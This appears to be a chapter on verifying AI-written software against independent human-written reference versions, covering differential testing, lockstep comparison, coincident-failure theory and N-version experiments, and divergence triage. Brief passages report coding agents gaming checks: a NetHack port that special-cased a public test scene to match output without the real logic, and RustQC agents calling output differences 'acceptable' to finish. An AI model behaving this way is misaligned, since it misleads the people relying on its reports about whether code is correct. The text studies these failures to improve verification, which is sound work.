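GitHub's mismatched timestamps are typical of the false alarms that come with live comparison. Each version read the clock separately, and because they ran one after the other, they could get different times. The team fixed this by reading the clock once and passing the time to both. The bank would have to do the same, or a payment made just before midnight could count towards Tuesday in one version and Wednesday in the other.

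Other data can also change between the two runs. Debian's copy of the instructions suggests measuring this noise by first comparing the old code with itself. If two runs of the old code give different results on 20 calls in a million, even a perfect new version will produce mismatches at about the same rate.

When the two versions use random numbers, the usual approach is to give both the same seed, the starting value for generating a random sequence. This works only if both draw their numbers in the same order and for the same purposes. A translation can reasonably be expected to do this, but a separately written version seldom will. The bank could instead supply the random numbers as part of the input, or compare the distribution of many results rather than individual ones.

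The comparison code can also be wrong. HelixForge, one of the projects that Li and colleagues describe, inserts known mutations into real DNA data. Its team compared it with an older tool using the same data and seeds, and called this comparison the most useful thing they built. But an early check raised a false alarm because of how it sampled the data, and the agents responded by changing a correct program, so someone has to examine the check before anyone edits either version.

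Side effects are harder to handle. If both versions of the bank's function add a 50-euro payment to the customer's daily total, the total rises by 100. For this reason, GitHub used Scientist only on code that reads data. The bank could have both versions receive the current total and return a decision, and let only the production version update the account. But then the reference works from a total that the production code calculated. If that total wrongly leaves out a refund, both versions start from the same error.

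The reference could instead keep its own totals. Comparing the two versions would then reveal the missing refund, but their totals would stay different for the rest of the day, so one fault could fill the log with divergences. The bank can limit this by recording each customer's first divergence and then copying one version's total to the other.

### Lockstep running and the Ladybird port

Lockstep running runs two versions together and compares them at each step, much as each Airbus computer continuously compares its command and monitoring channels. The developers of the Ladybird browser used lockstep running to check their AI-assisted translation of the front end of the browser's JavaScript engine. The front end reads a JavaScript program, builds a tree representing its structure, and converts the tree into bytecode, the simple instructions that the rest of the engine executes.

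Kling (2026), in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, describes directing two coding agents through hundreds of small prompts to translate this code from C++ to Rust. The work produced about 25,000 lines in two weeks, and Kling estimates it would have taken several months by hand. From the start, the new version's output had to match the old one's byte for byte, and Kling verified this for both the trees and the bytecode. The port caused no regressions in the 52,898 tests of test262, the standard test suite for JavaScript, or in Ladybird's own 12,461 tests.

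Kling also browsed the web with both versions running, while the browser checked that their output matched for every piece of JavaScript it encountered. The Rust version runs by default, setting LIBJS_CPP=1 switches to the C++ version, and setting LIBJS_COMPARE_PIPELINES=1 runs both and compares them (Ladybird, 2026). Ordinary users therefore avoid the overhead of running both versions, and any developer can repeat the comparison after a change.

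Byte-for-byte agreement is an unusually strict standard. To meet it, Kling had the Rust version imitate details such as how the C++ compiler assigns registers, the numbered slots in which bytecode keeps its values. A team writing from the JavaScript specification would make different choices, so its bytecode would differ almost everywhere even if both versions were correct. Requiring identical output is therefore best suited to translations.

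Independent versions can still run in lockstep if the specification lists the points where they must agree. The bank could require each version to report the day's total before making a decision. Each such requirement leaves the authors less freedom to solve the problem differently, so the specification should include few.

### What counts as equal

Research software projects differ widely in how closely two versions must match to count as "equal". *An Agentic Workflow for Legacy HPC Modernization* (2026) used a strict standard, requiring the agents that modernised 56,448 lines of the chemistry program GAMESS to reproduce its test outputs to the last printed digit. The projects that Li and colleagues collected also used a range of looser standards.

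| Software | What had to match | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HI.SIM, simulates DNA sequencing | Every byte of the output | Identical |
| GAMESS, its core for two-electron integrals | Test outputs to the last printed digit | All 12 files matched |
| MHCflurry, predicts targets for immune cells | Predictions, within a small tolerance | Agreed on 315 combinations |
| hifiasm, assembles genomes | Order of the reads, as a stand-in for quality | Matched on held-out synthetic data |
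| rustar-aligner, locates RNA fragments in a genome | Five output fields, leaving out random choices between ties | 99.815% and 99.883% agreement for two kinds of data |
| bayesm, fits statistical models | Average estimates, within 0.25 standard deviations | Within the limit |

Looser standards are often unavoidable because two correct programs may add the same decimals in a different order and get slightly different sums. But a tolerance can hide a systematic error. Suppose the bank's production version always rounds interest down when it should round to the nearest cent. No result is wrong by more than one cent, so a one-cent tolerance hides the error, yet customers lose about 5,000 euros over a million calculations. The bank would notice if it also checked whether the differences average to zero.

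The rustar-aligner project shows that exact agreement can take a lot of work and still leave things out. The program is an AI-written replacement for STAR, a widely used tool that is no longer actively maintained. The agents stalled at about 90% agreement because several faults overlapped. Correcting one made the test results worse, so the agents kept undoing their own work. The team solved this by adding debugging output to both programs and following single reads (short fragments of sequence) through each until their behavior differed. One recurring fault was a variant of the bank's mistake, using "greater than or equal to" where STAR has "greater than".

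The final comparison used 10,000 reads from yeast, and neither program located a read that the other missed. By the formula above, the programs could still differ this way on up to 3 reads in 10,000, or about 56,000 reads in a dataset of 186 million, the size that the RustQC team used. The comparison also covered only five fields. Running the program in a real analysis pipeline revealed errors in other fields, including one that doubled the reported average quality of the data.

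Statistical software needs another kind of standard, because two correct runs give different random results. The bayesm team compared the average estimate for each quantity, *m*, and required

|*m*(new) − *m*(old)| / *s*(old) ≤ 0.25,

where *s*(old) is the standard deviation of the old program's estimates. The basic rewrite passed. The team then had agents add new sampling methods, and one of these also passed the test of averages while giving biased results for a quantity the test did not cover.

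A different test, simulation-based calibration, exposed the bias. The researchers drew a true value at random, generated artificial data from it, ran the program on the data, and noted where the true value ranked among the program's estimates. Over many repetitions, a correct program puts the true value at every rank equally often, but here the ranks were skewed to one side. The test needs no second version because the researchers know the right answer in advance, and it is a useful supplement where two programs can only agree approximately.

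People should decide which differences are acceptable before the comparison starts. In the RustQC project, the agents usually noticed small differences from the old output but tended to declare them "acceptable" to finish the task.

Programs that process events in different orders can instead be compared by their final state. At midnight, the bank could compare each customer's total in the two versions, ignoring the order in which they handled the day's payments. But if the production version applies a refund six hours late, the totals still agree at midnight as long as no customer tried to make a payment that depended on the refund during those hours. The comparison would then miss that the production version would have wrongly refused such a payment.

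### Two ports of NetHack

*Hunting Zombies* (Bau, 2026) describes a 2026 programming contest in which coding agents translate the computer game NetHack from C to JavaScript. The contest showed how an AI-written program can match a reference's output without matching its internal workings. The original game has 442,901 lines of code. The organisers test each port on 88 recorded games, half of them secret. After every key press, the port should draw the same screen of text as the original, about 22,000 screens in all. The tests also track the game's calls for random numbers.

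In one of the public games, a knight's pony bites a zombie and destroys it. Two of the leading ports draw these screens correctly. In the port by Owen Lockwood's agent, the program rolls for damage, subtracts the damage from the zombie's hit points, and removes the zombie because it has none left. The pony then grows stronger for the kill, as the rules require.

The port by Florian Brand's agent, called Xeophon, instead contains a special case for a saddled pony. It rolls the dice to keep the sequence of random numbers in step with the original, but discards the results. It then prints that the zombie is destroyed and deletes it from the list of monsters. In the original game, the bite takes away the zombie's last 2 hit points, and the kill raises the pony's own maximum from 7 to 8. In Xeophon's port, the zombie is deleted with 2 hit points left and the pony's maximum stays at 7.

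A reviewer who found this code would reject it, but would have to find it among about 130,000 lines that the agent wrote in five weeks. To expose such errors automatically, Lockwood altered the original game to record hidden facts after every key press, such as each monster's position and hit points, and had the port record the same facts. A comparison program then stopped at the first disagreement and reported the nearby C code. The agent now had to correct the fight itself as well as draw the right screen.

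In mid-July Xeophon led the category for AI agents and Lockwood's entry was fourth. Xeophon's score was nearly perfect on the public games but much lower on the secret ones, while Lockwood's fell far less. In one secret game, Xeophon put a monster three squares from its proper place, and the error did not show on screen for 60 key presses because the monster was in the dark. The comparison of hidden facts may explain only part of the difference in scores, because the contest isn't a controlled experiment and Lockwood also organised the work around individual C functions and rejected changes that undid earlier progress. The comparison also covers only the facts that Lockwood chose to record.

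The case matters for any organisation that lets an agent work towards agreement with its reference, because agreement on inputs the agent has seen is weak evidence when the agent may have written code for just those inputs. In a milder form of this problem, the AI's early proposals in the hifiasm project fixed the size of data structures to suit the small development dataset. The project's developer tested promising changes on separate data. The bank should likewise hide some inputs from the agent, and replace any that it reveals when reporting a failure.

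Comparing internal values can also find errors much sooner. Suppose the production version ignores refunds, which 2% of customers receive on a given day, and only one in a thousand of those customers is close enough to the limit for the refund to change the decision. The two versions' decisions then differ for 2 customers in 100,000, and the bank needs about 150,000 random tests for a 95% chance of seeing a difference. The daily totals differ for 2 customers in 100, so comparing those as well reduces the number of tests needed to about 150.

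Giving an agent all of this detail carries a risk. Lockwood wanted a faithful translation, so it helped the agent to see exactly where the original differed. But if the bank shows its agent the reference's internal values after each divergence, the agent will gradually reproduce the reference's logic, including its mistakes. The engineers can instead look at the values themselves and tell the agent only which rule in the specification to reread.

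## How often human-written and AI-written versions make the same mistake

Comparing the two versions cannot expose a payment that both get wrong in the same way, no matter how many inputs the bank compares. How often that happens depends on how reliable each version is and on whether both tend to fail on the same inputs.

### A formula for coincident failures

Suppose the AI wrote the authorisation function many times over from the same specification. On any given input *x*, some share of these programs would fail. Call that share *a*(*x*), and let *h*(*x*) be the corresponding share if many teams of engineers wrote the reference. The bank has only one program of each kind, so for the bank *a*(*x*) and *h*(*x*) are the chances that its own two versions fail on *x*. If the authors worked separately, the chance that both fail on *x* is *a*(*x*) times *h*(*x*). Averaging over all the inputs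 that the program meets in use gives

P(both fail) = E[*a* × *h*] = E[*a*] × E[*h*] + Cov(*a*, *h*),

where E means the average over inputs. The product E[*a*] × E[*h*] is the answer if failures are independent. The covariance, Cov(*a*, *h*), is the average of (*a* − E[*a*]) × (*h* − E[*h*]). It is positive if the AI tends to fail on the same inputs as people, and negative if it tends to fail on different ones.

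Suppose the AI-written version fails on 0.1% of payments and the human-written version on 0.2%. Suppose also that one payment in a hundred is hard to handle, perhaps because it follows a refund, and that most of both versions' failures occur on these payments.

| Payments | Share of all payments | AI version fails | Human version fails | Both fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | 1% | 9% | 18% | 1.62% |
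| Easy | 99% | about 0.01% | about 0.02% | about 0.000002% |
| All | 100% | 0.1% | 0.2% | about 0.0162% |

If the two versions failed independently, both would be wrong on 0.1% × 0.2% = 0.0002% of payments. Coincident failures are 81 times as common as that. In a million payments, the AI's version makes 1,000 errors, and the reference is also wrong on 162 of them. Authorisation is a yes-or-no decision, so two wrong answers always match. Comparing the versions therefore misses all 162, about 16% of the AI's errors, and catches the other 838.

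If different payments are hard for people and for the AI, the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose the AI has its 9% failure rate on payments after a refund, while the engineers have their 18% rate on an equally small group of payments made around midnight. Each version's overall failure rate is the same as before, but both fail on only about 0.4 payments in a million, a fifth of what independence would give.

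All of this assumes that the authors worked separately. If an engineer accepts an autocompleted line from the model that wrote the production version, the chance that both versions fail on the affected inputs is higher than *a* × *h*.

### One source of versions or two

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) analyses versions that all come from one source, such as teams of similar programmers. In that case *a* and *h* are the same function, and the covariance becomes its variance. This variance is positive unless every input is equally likely to cause a failure, so programs from one source will on average fail together more often than independence predicts, even if nobody copied anything.

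Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Each lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails in 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 26% of tosses, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent. The gap is small here, but it grows when failures are rare and cluster on a few inputs. In one of their calculations, the average version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 and about 99% of inputs never cause a failure. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would cut the failure rate by more than five orders of magnitude. In their model, it cuts the rate by about two, and getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions instead of five. They had to invent the distribution of difficulty across inputs because there was little data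 on it.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that come from different development methods. The two functions can then differ, so the covariance can be negative, and a pair of versions can in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent. This is the main theoretical argument for having people write the reference instead of asking the AI for a second version. It shows only that an advantage is possible, and experiments are needed to find out whether people and AI find different inputs hard.

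Both models also describe averages over all the pairs that might have been written. An organisation has one particular pair, which may be much better or worse than average.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

The classic experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), used only human programmers. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 Pascal programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any books but could not discuss the project with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same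 faults from all of them.

Knight and Leveson then ran a million random tests and compared each program's 241 results with those of a "gold" program, which had been tested several million times in an earlier project. They counted a program as failing a test if any of its results differed. Two programs that failed the same test may therefore have given different wrong results, and comparing them directly would have revealed the difference. So the figures for shared failures are upper limits on how many failures a direct comparison would miss.

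Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

For someone comparing just two versions, the share of one program's failures that the other repeats matters more. The published counts imply that the average program failed 702 times in the million tests, and that two programs picked at random failed together about 13 times, compared with 0.4 if failures were independent. A second program would therefore have shared fewer than 2% of the first one's failures on average. That is fairly encouraging for comparison, even though it is some 36 times what the theory of the day assumed.

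Pairs varied widely around the average. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and an Irvine program failed on all of those tests, so comparing the two might have caught none of those failures. But of the 90 pairs that combined a flawed program from each university, 54 never failed on the same test.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. The faults confined to one program include simple slips, such as typing *y*[*i*] for *y*[*j*]. The shared faults they describe are misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when the computer rounds. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Because the surrounding code differed, that omission caused 231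 failures in one program and 37 in another. The first program also failed on all 37 of those tests.

There are two possible explanations for these shared mistakes. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, as Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes. Or programmers may make many unrelated slips, but compilers and tests catch those first and leave the shared misunderstandings. If the second explanation is right, a larger share of the remaining failures will coincide as both versions become better tested. A reference would then catch errors mostly early on, and would be least able to catch those that survive for years.

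Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one application they studied. Most of their programmers had less than a year of work experience, although the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. The programs were 327 to 1,004 lines long, which is tiny for a whole system but reasonable for a reference, since, as they point out, few projects could afford to duplicate more than their most critical functions. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the paper anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating what the experiment had done.

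### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with AI coding agents in place of students. They gave the original specification, word for word, to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, drawn from five agents, 23 models and three languages (Python, Rust and Pascal). Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. They then ran those 48 on a million random tests and checked the results against a new reference implementation in Python.

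| Per million tests | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Versions | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which at least two versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |
| Average failures of one version | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures that two versions share | 13 | 57 |
| Average failures of a majority vote among three | 37 | 131 |

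The averages for pairs, and all the averages for 1986, are calculated from the published counts. The agents' programs failed together on fewer tests than the students' did, but when they did, many failed at once, which can't be seen in the headline totals. The voting results imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. As a result, two agent programs picked at random shared about 15% of an average program's failures, compared with less than 2% for the students' programs.

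Most of these coincident failures come from one mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the programs work out the circle that passes through all three points and check its radius. But if the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle whose diameter is the longest side contains them. The programs therefore reject points that do fit.

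Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. An ambiguous angle comparison caused a smaller group of failures, but the circle mistake looks like an ordinary error, because the specification is clear about what to check and the programs check something else. Changing the programming language did little to prevent it. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least one test, 81 of the 146 pairs in different languages failed exactly the same tests. Changing the agent helped only slightly, since 87 of the 158 pairs from different agents failed exactly the same tests, compared with 34 of the 52 from the same agent.

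People seem to have made the circle mistake less often than the agents did. If a similar share of the students had made it, about ten of their 27 programs would have failed together on hundreds of tests, but no more than eight ever failed together. The random inputs may have differed between the two experiments, however. Nobody appears to have compared the students' programs with the agents' programs on the same inputs, which would be the most direct test of a human reference that this specification allows.

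### Whether correlated versions are still worth having

Some researchers responded to the 1986 result by arguing that versions can be useful without being independent. Ron and colleagues cite Les Hatton, who argued in 1997 that a system with several versions may still be considerably more reliable in practice. The students' programs support this. A vote among three of them failed on about 37 tests in a million, compared with 702 for a single program, so it was about 19 times as reliable. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one test in a million. Knight and Leveson had denied only that voting would help as much as the theory predicted.

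Voting among three of the agents' programs cut the average from 387 failures to 131, about a third as many. Most of that drop came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures. A vote protects well against a single bad program but does little about the circle mistake, which passes the vote whenever two of the three programs contain it.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) argue in *Modelling software design diversity* that software development gives very variable results, so insurance against an unusually bad version is a good reason to build separate ones. The same argument applies to a reference. The bank cannot tell beforehand whether the AI's next rewrite of the authorisation function will be the one in 48 that fails 27 times as often as the average, but comparing it with almost any competent program would quickly expose it.

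Better working practices may also reduce the overlap. Almeida and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment by Cai, Lyu and Vouk as evidence that trained programmers, a stable specification and a cleaner development process can sharply reduce coincident failures. However, Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separate software versions for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. The engineers who write the bank's reference should therefore be free to question the people who wrote the payment rules, even though they can't look at the AI's code.

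### Twelve models on 224 problems

A single specification may have unusual traps, even if it is well studied. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 problems from programming contests. Twelve models wrote programs in five languages with three prompt styles, producing five programs for each combination. The researchers discarded the 40.8% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, much as Knight and Leveson had required programs to pass an acceptance test.

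They then counted how many failed tests each pair of programs shared. If one program fails *F*₁ of *T* tests and another fails *F*₂, they would share *F*₁*F*₂/*T* failures on average by chance. Two programs that fail 6 and 5 of 30 tests should therefore share one failure, so if they share four, the overlap is probably not due to chance. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would explain, and on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, 71.8% did. The bank's error at exactly 500 euros was also an edge case, so AI programs share mistakes most on the kind of input where a second opinion would be most useful.

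Voting helped only a little. The average program solved a problem completely 88% of the time, compared with 90% for a vote of three and 91% for a vote of five. These gains were 43% and 44% of what would have been possible if the versions had failed independently. When all the versions came from the same model, the proportions fell to 27% and 24%. The style of prompt made almost no difference. The best pair of models scored 97%, slightly below the 98% that the better of the two scored on its own.

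Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. In one problem, which was to decide how values on a grid connect, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most had the same underlying flaw of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, instead of checking the layout. The researchers call this diversity an illusion. That may be fair when programs vote on an answer, but the different failure patterns can still help when their outputs are compared. Two programs that implement the same misconception differently will disagree on some inputs, and an engineer who investigates one of those disagreements may find the misconception behind them all.

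The study probably overstates how often the best current systems fail, because it leaves out the strongest models and excludes problems that most programs solved. Its finding about where they fail may be more reliable, because the stronger models in the sample still tended to repeat their own mistakes, though those mistakes were less similar to other models' mistakes.

### Human programs paired with AI programs

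The studies so far compare people with people or AI with AI. Almeida and colleagues paired the two, which makes their July 2026 study the closest available evidence on a human-only reference. The three contest tasks came from the UVa Online Judge:

- *3n+1* starts from a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Given two numbers, *i* and *j*, the program must find the longest such sequence for any starting number between them.
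- *Factors and Factorials* asks how many times each prime number appears in the factorisation of *N*!, the product of all whole numbers up to *N*.
- *Factovisors* asks whether one number divides the factorial of another.

The human programs all predate AI assistance. For each author and language, Almeida and colleagues kept the first program that passed at least one test. To get the AI programs, they gave the problem statement to 14 models, five commercial and nine with open weights, and asked for programs in C, C++, Java and Pascal. They again dropped any program that failed every test.

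| Task | Tests | Human programs (flawless) | Commercial models' programs (flawless) | Open-weight models' programs (flawless) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3n+1 | 5,000 | 15,295 (52%) | 5,919 (96%) | 11,933 (49%) |
| Factors and Factorials | 99 | 2,840 (74%) | 4,244 (12%) | 2,141 (32%) |
| Factovisors | 5,000 | 935 (59%) | 5,382 (76%) | 10,881 (16%) |

Their measure of success is the ratio

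*R* = (average failure rate of a single program) / (rate at which both programs in a pair fail).

If single programs fail on a fraction *p* of inputs and the failures are independent, then *R* = 1/*p*. When two programs are about equally reliable, 1/*R* is the share of one program's failures that the other also has, and therefore the largest share that comparing them could miss. Because many of the programs were poor, Almeida and colleagues removed the worst ones step by step and recalculated *R* each time the average failure rate dropped.

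| Task and average failure rate | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each | If independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3n+1, 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors, 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

In both rows, the mixed pairs share the smallest percentage of failures. For 3n+1, a human program shares about 0.016% of an AI program's failures, compared with 0.6% for two human programs. For Factovisors, mixed pairs share about 0.25%, or 0.08% if the AI program comes from a commercial model. The Factovisors pairs still fail together about 250 times as often as independent programs would.

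Drawing two programs at random from a mixed pool of human and AI programs worked less well, because many of the pairs contained two human programs. For 3n+1 at the same failure rate, the ratio was only 561. An organisation would have to make sure that each pair has one version of each kind, as a human-only rule does.

### Where people and models failed

Results for individual tests help explain the advantage of mixed pairs. For 3n+1, Almeida and colleagues found 3,725 tests that were hard for people. People failed them about 43% of the time, while commercial models failed them only about 2.5% of the time.

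The number 3,725 points to the probable cause. The tests combine every *i* from 1 to 100 with every *j* from 1 to 50, and *i* is larger than *j* in exactly 3,725 of those combinations. Many of the programmers almost certainly assumed that the smaller number always comes first. As with the bank's refunds, the specification left a gap, and thousands of programmers filled it with the same natural guess. Exactly 3,725 tests were also hard for the open-weight models, so they probably made the same assumption.

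The commercial models may have handled these inputs better because they read the problem more carefully, or because they had learned about this trap from online material. Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that solutions and discussions of such contest problems have been online for years. A bank's private rules aren't discussed online, so an AI may be as likely as an engineer to guess wrongly about refunds.

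In Factors and Factorials, by contrast, commercial models failed more than 20% of the time on 98 of the 99 tests, while people had only moderate trouble with most of them. Almeida and colleagues suggest that the models often missed the exact output format that the judge expected. Such failures hardly overlap with human errors in arithmetic, but they are weak evidence about whether people and AI reason differently. The bank normalises outputs before comparing them, which would remove many of these failures.

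Factovisors is the most informative of the three because its failures are spread over many tests and do not seem to come from one trap or from formatting. People had moderate difficulty with 3,926 of the 5,000 tests, while commercial models had little difficulty with 4,128. Both groups' failure rates varied widely from test to test. Mixed pairs of one human-written and one AI-written program did better than all-human or all-AI pairs, though nowhere near as well as independent programs would.

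### How far to trust the ratios

For 3n+1, some mixed pairs failed together less often than independent versions would, the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller had said was possible. The most extreme result came from pairing human-written versions with versions from open-weight models. At an average failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the ratio of the single-version failure rate to the joint failure rate exceeded 2.9 million, compared with 100,000 under independence.

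Almeida and colleagues themselves call this figure deceptive, because a weak model fails more or less at random, so its failures seldom coincide with a person's, and the pair's reliability comes almost entirely from the human program. They call this the "improvement paradox". The size of the sample suggests another explanation. For the average to be so low, nearly all the programs left in the pools, about 8,000 human and 6,000 AI, must be flawless. Across all their pairings and all 5,000 tests, a ratio of 2.9 million corresponds to roughly one coincident failure, and a second would have halved the ratio. A single event is too little evidence for conclusions about how people and models think.

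The other ratios at very low failure rates have a similar weakness. For Factors and Factorials at 1 in 100,000, Almeida and colleagues report 2,093 for two human programs and 1,206 for two AI programs, and conclude that people did much better. But the human pool contains 2,091 flawless programs and the AI pool 1,205. Adding two flawed programs to the human pool and one to the AI pool would give exactly the reported ratios if the calculation sometimes paired a program with itself. The ratios therefore measure the number of flawless programs in each pool, and provide almost no evidence about whether the programs fail differently.

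A mixed pair can't contain the same program twice, so this way of calculating favours mixed pairs. For Factovisors, a rough correction raises the ratio for two human programs from 212 to about 340, compared with 407 for mixed pairs. The ratio for mixed pairs is then about a fifth higher, instead of nearly twice as high.

Almeida and colleagues urge caution about results at these extremes, since one remaining fault can dominate a pool. Butler and Finelli had already argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent when the required failure rate is extremely low.

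The study also reports much lower ratios. In one analysis, Almeida and colleagues kept all the programs that had passed at least one test and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Higher temperatures made the AI programs' failures more varied but had no effect on pairs of one human and one AI program. The ratios for these pairs stayed at about 2.3 for 3n+1, 8.2 for Factors and Factorials, and 15.2 for Factovisors, which means that both programs failed together about 43%, 12% and 7% as often as a single program failed. Most of these AI programs came from the weaker models, and many of the human ones were first attempts, so a careful organisation should do better. Anyone who quotes the ratios in the thousands should add that they apply only after somebody has removed nearly all the faulty programs.

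A bank's reference would fall somewhere between those extremes. Its engineers would test and correct it thoroughly, which is different from selecting the best of several thousand programs, and Knight and Leveson's results suggest that the faults left after testing may be the ones that people share. The AI's version would also differ from those in the study, where the models answered a prompt once. A current coding agent can run its program and fix what fails, which should remove many of the simpler errors that people and AI probably share least.

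The tasks are also a limitation, because each has one correct answer for every input and never changes, while payment rules interact with each other and change every year. Almeida and colleagues list the age of the human code as a weakness, since most programmers now work with AI help. That matters less here, because code written without AI is a fair stand-in for a reference whose programmers are not allowed to use it. The contest programs can't represent the second and third years of maintenance, when the same few engineers have edited the reference many times. No experiment has yet measured coincident failures between human and AI versions over such a period.

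## What to do when the two versions disagree

When the two outputs differ, the bank still has to find out why. It is risky to assume that the AI's code is wrong, because engineers may then change a production version that was right.

### What can cause a divergence

There are five main causes:

- The production version contains a fault, such as the missing equals sign at 500 euros.
- The reference contains a fault.
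- The specification is ambiguous, or is itself wrong.
- The outputs differ but both are correct. The textbook chapter *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues* gives the example of an equation with several roots, where two correct programs may return different ones.
- The comparison is flawed, for instance because the two versions did not receive the same input.

A hardware fault once made the Space Shuttle's primary computers disagree, even though they ran identical software. Computer 4 began to disagree with the other three, and later computer 2 did too. NASA's *Test Stories* traces this to a cracked diode that shortened some of the signals on a data line. Computer 4 missed them first because it had the least sensitive receiver.

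*How We Built Cedar* (2024) gives an unusually complete list of real divergences. Cedar is Amazon's language for writing rules about who may do what in an application. Its engineers wrote the production version in Rust and a simpler model of it in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, then compared the two on millions of random inputs a day. They wrote both versions themselves, without AI. Of the ten divergences listed, the paper attributes two to errors in the production code and one to an error in the model, which rejected the valid internet address "::". For the other seven, it records only how the versions differed. Two of these were mismatched names, such as "lt" in one version and "lessThan" in the other, and another probably reflects a fault the team found in an outside package for reading internet addresses.

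### A triage procedure

The bank can save effort by ruling out the cheap explanations first:

1. Run both versions again on the recorded input, from the recorded starting state. If the outputs now match, suspect the comparison, since one version may have timed out or read the clock at a different moment. The logs should also show what input each version actually received the first time.
2. Reduce the input to the smallest one that still causes the divergence, and check whether it matches an earlier case.
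3. Look for the difference in a written list of those the bank has already agreed to accept.
4. Ask two people who have not seen either output to work out the right answer from the specification. If they agree and can point to the rule that settles it, go on to step 5. If they disagree, or can't find a rule, the owner of the payment rules has to decide.
5. Follow the case through both programs to the first intermediate value that differs, and compare it with the calculation from step 4. To close the case, the bank needs a particular faulty line and a correction that produces the right answer. Both programs may contain one.

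When GitHub replaced its merging code, it worked through the mismatches in roughly this order, starting with the timeouts and timestamps. It describes three cases in which the results themselves still differed, two of them because of faults in the old code. One involved the file with 768 conflicts. In the other, one person had deleted a file while another had changed its permissions, and the old code deleted the file without reporting a conflict. The third case came from the step missing from the new code, which the engineers found by tracing both programs side by side.

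Shrinking the failing test (step 2) can make the work that follows much easier. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes how Amazon tested ShardStore, part of its S3 storage service, against small reference models. One failing test began as a sequence of 61 operations, with nine crashes and 226 kilobytes of written data. The testing tool automatically cut it to six operations, with one crash and two bytes of data. Diagnosis was still slow manual work for the developers, and the fault in this case was in the reference model.

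Step 4 assumes that the specification is right, which it may not be. *JEST* (Park, An and colleagues, 2021) generated tests from the official JavaScript specification and ran them on four JavaScript engines. It treated a test that only a few engines failed as a sign of likely bugs in those engines, and a test that most failed as a sign of a likely bug in the specification. It found 44 bugs in the engines and 27 in the specification. In one place, the specification was missing a question mark that tells the reader to pass an error on. Read literally, the text required a certain comparison to return "false" where the engines reported an error.

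The bank has too few versions for this kind of count, but the same problem can make the two versions disagree. If the AI follows a badly worded rule literally and the engineers quietly implement what the bank obviously meant, the reference gives the better answer and the document needs correcting.

### Why the reference may be the one at fault

In the earlier example, the AI's version fails on 0.1% of payments and the reference fails on 0.2%. In a million payments, only the AI's version is wrong on 838, and only the reference is wrong on 1,838. The reference is therefore at fault in about 69% of the 2,676 disagreements.

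For a yes-or-no decision, if the production version fails at rate *a*, the reference at rate *h*, and both together at rate *b*, the reference's share of the disagreements is

(*h* − *b*) / (*a* + *h* − 2*b*).

Now suppose the AI-written version improves until it fails on only 0.001% of payments, or 10 in a million, while the human-written reference still fails on 0.2%, or 2,000 in a million. If the two never fail on the same payment, the reference is wrong in 2,000 of every 2,010 disagreements, or about 99.5%. Any overlap between their failures makes that share higher.

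At that rate, an engineer who investigates 100 unrelated alarms has about a 61% chance of never finding a fault in the production version. This is likely to cause alarm fatigue, where the engineer stops looking carefully and assumes that the next alarm also comes from an error in the reference.

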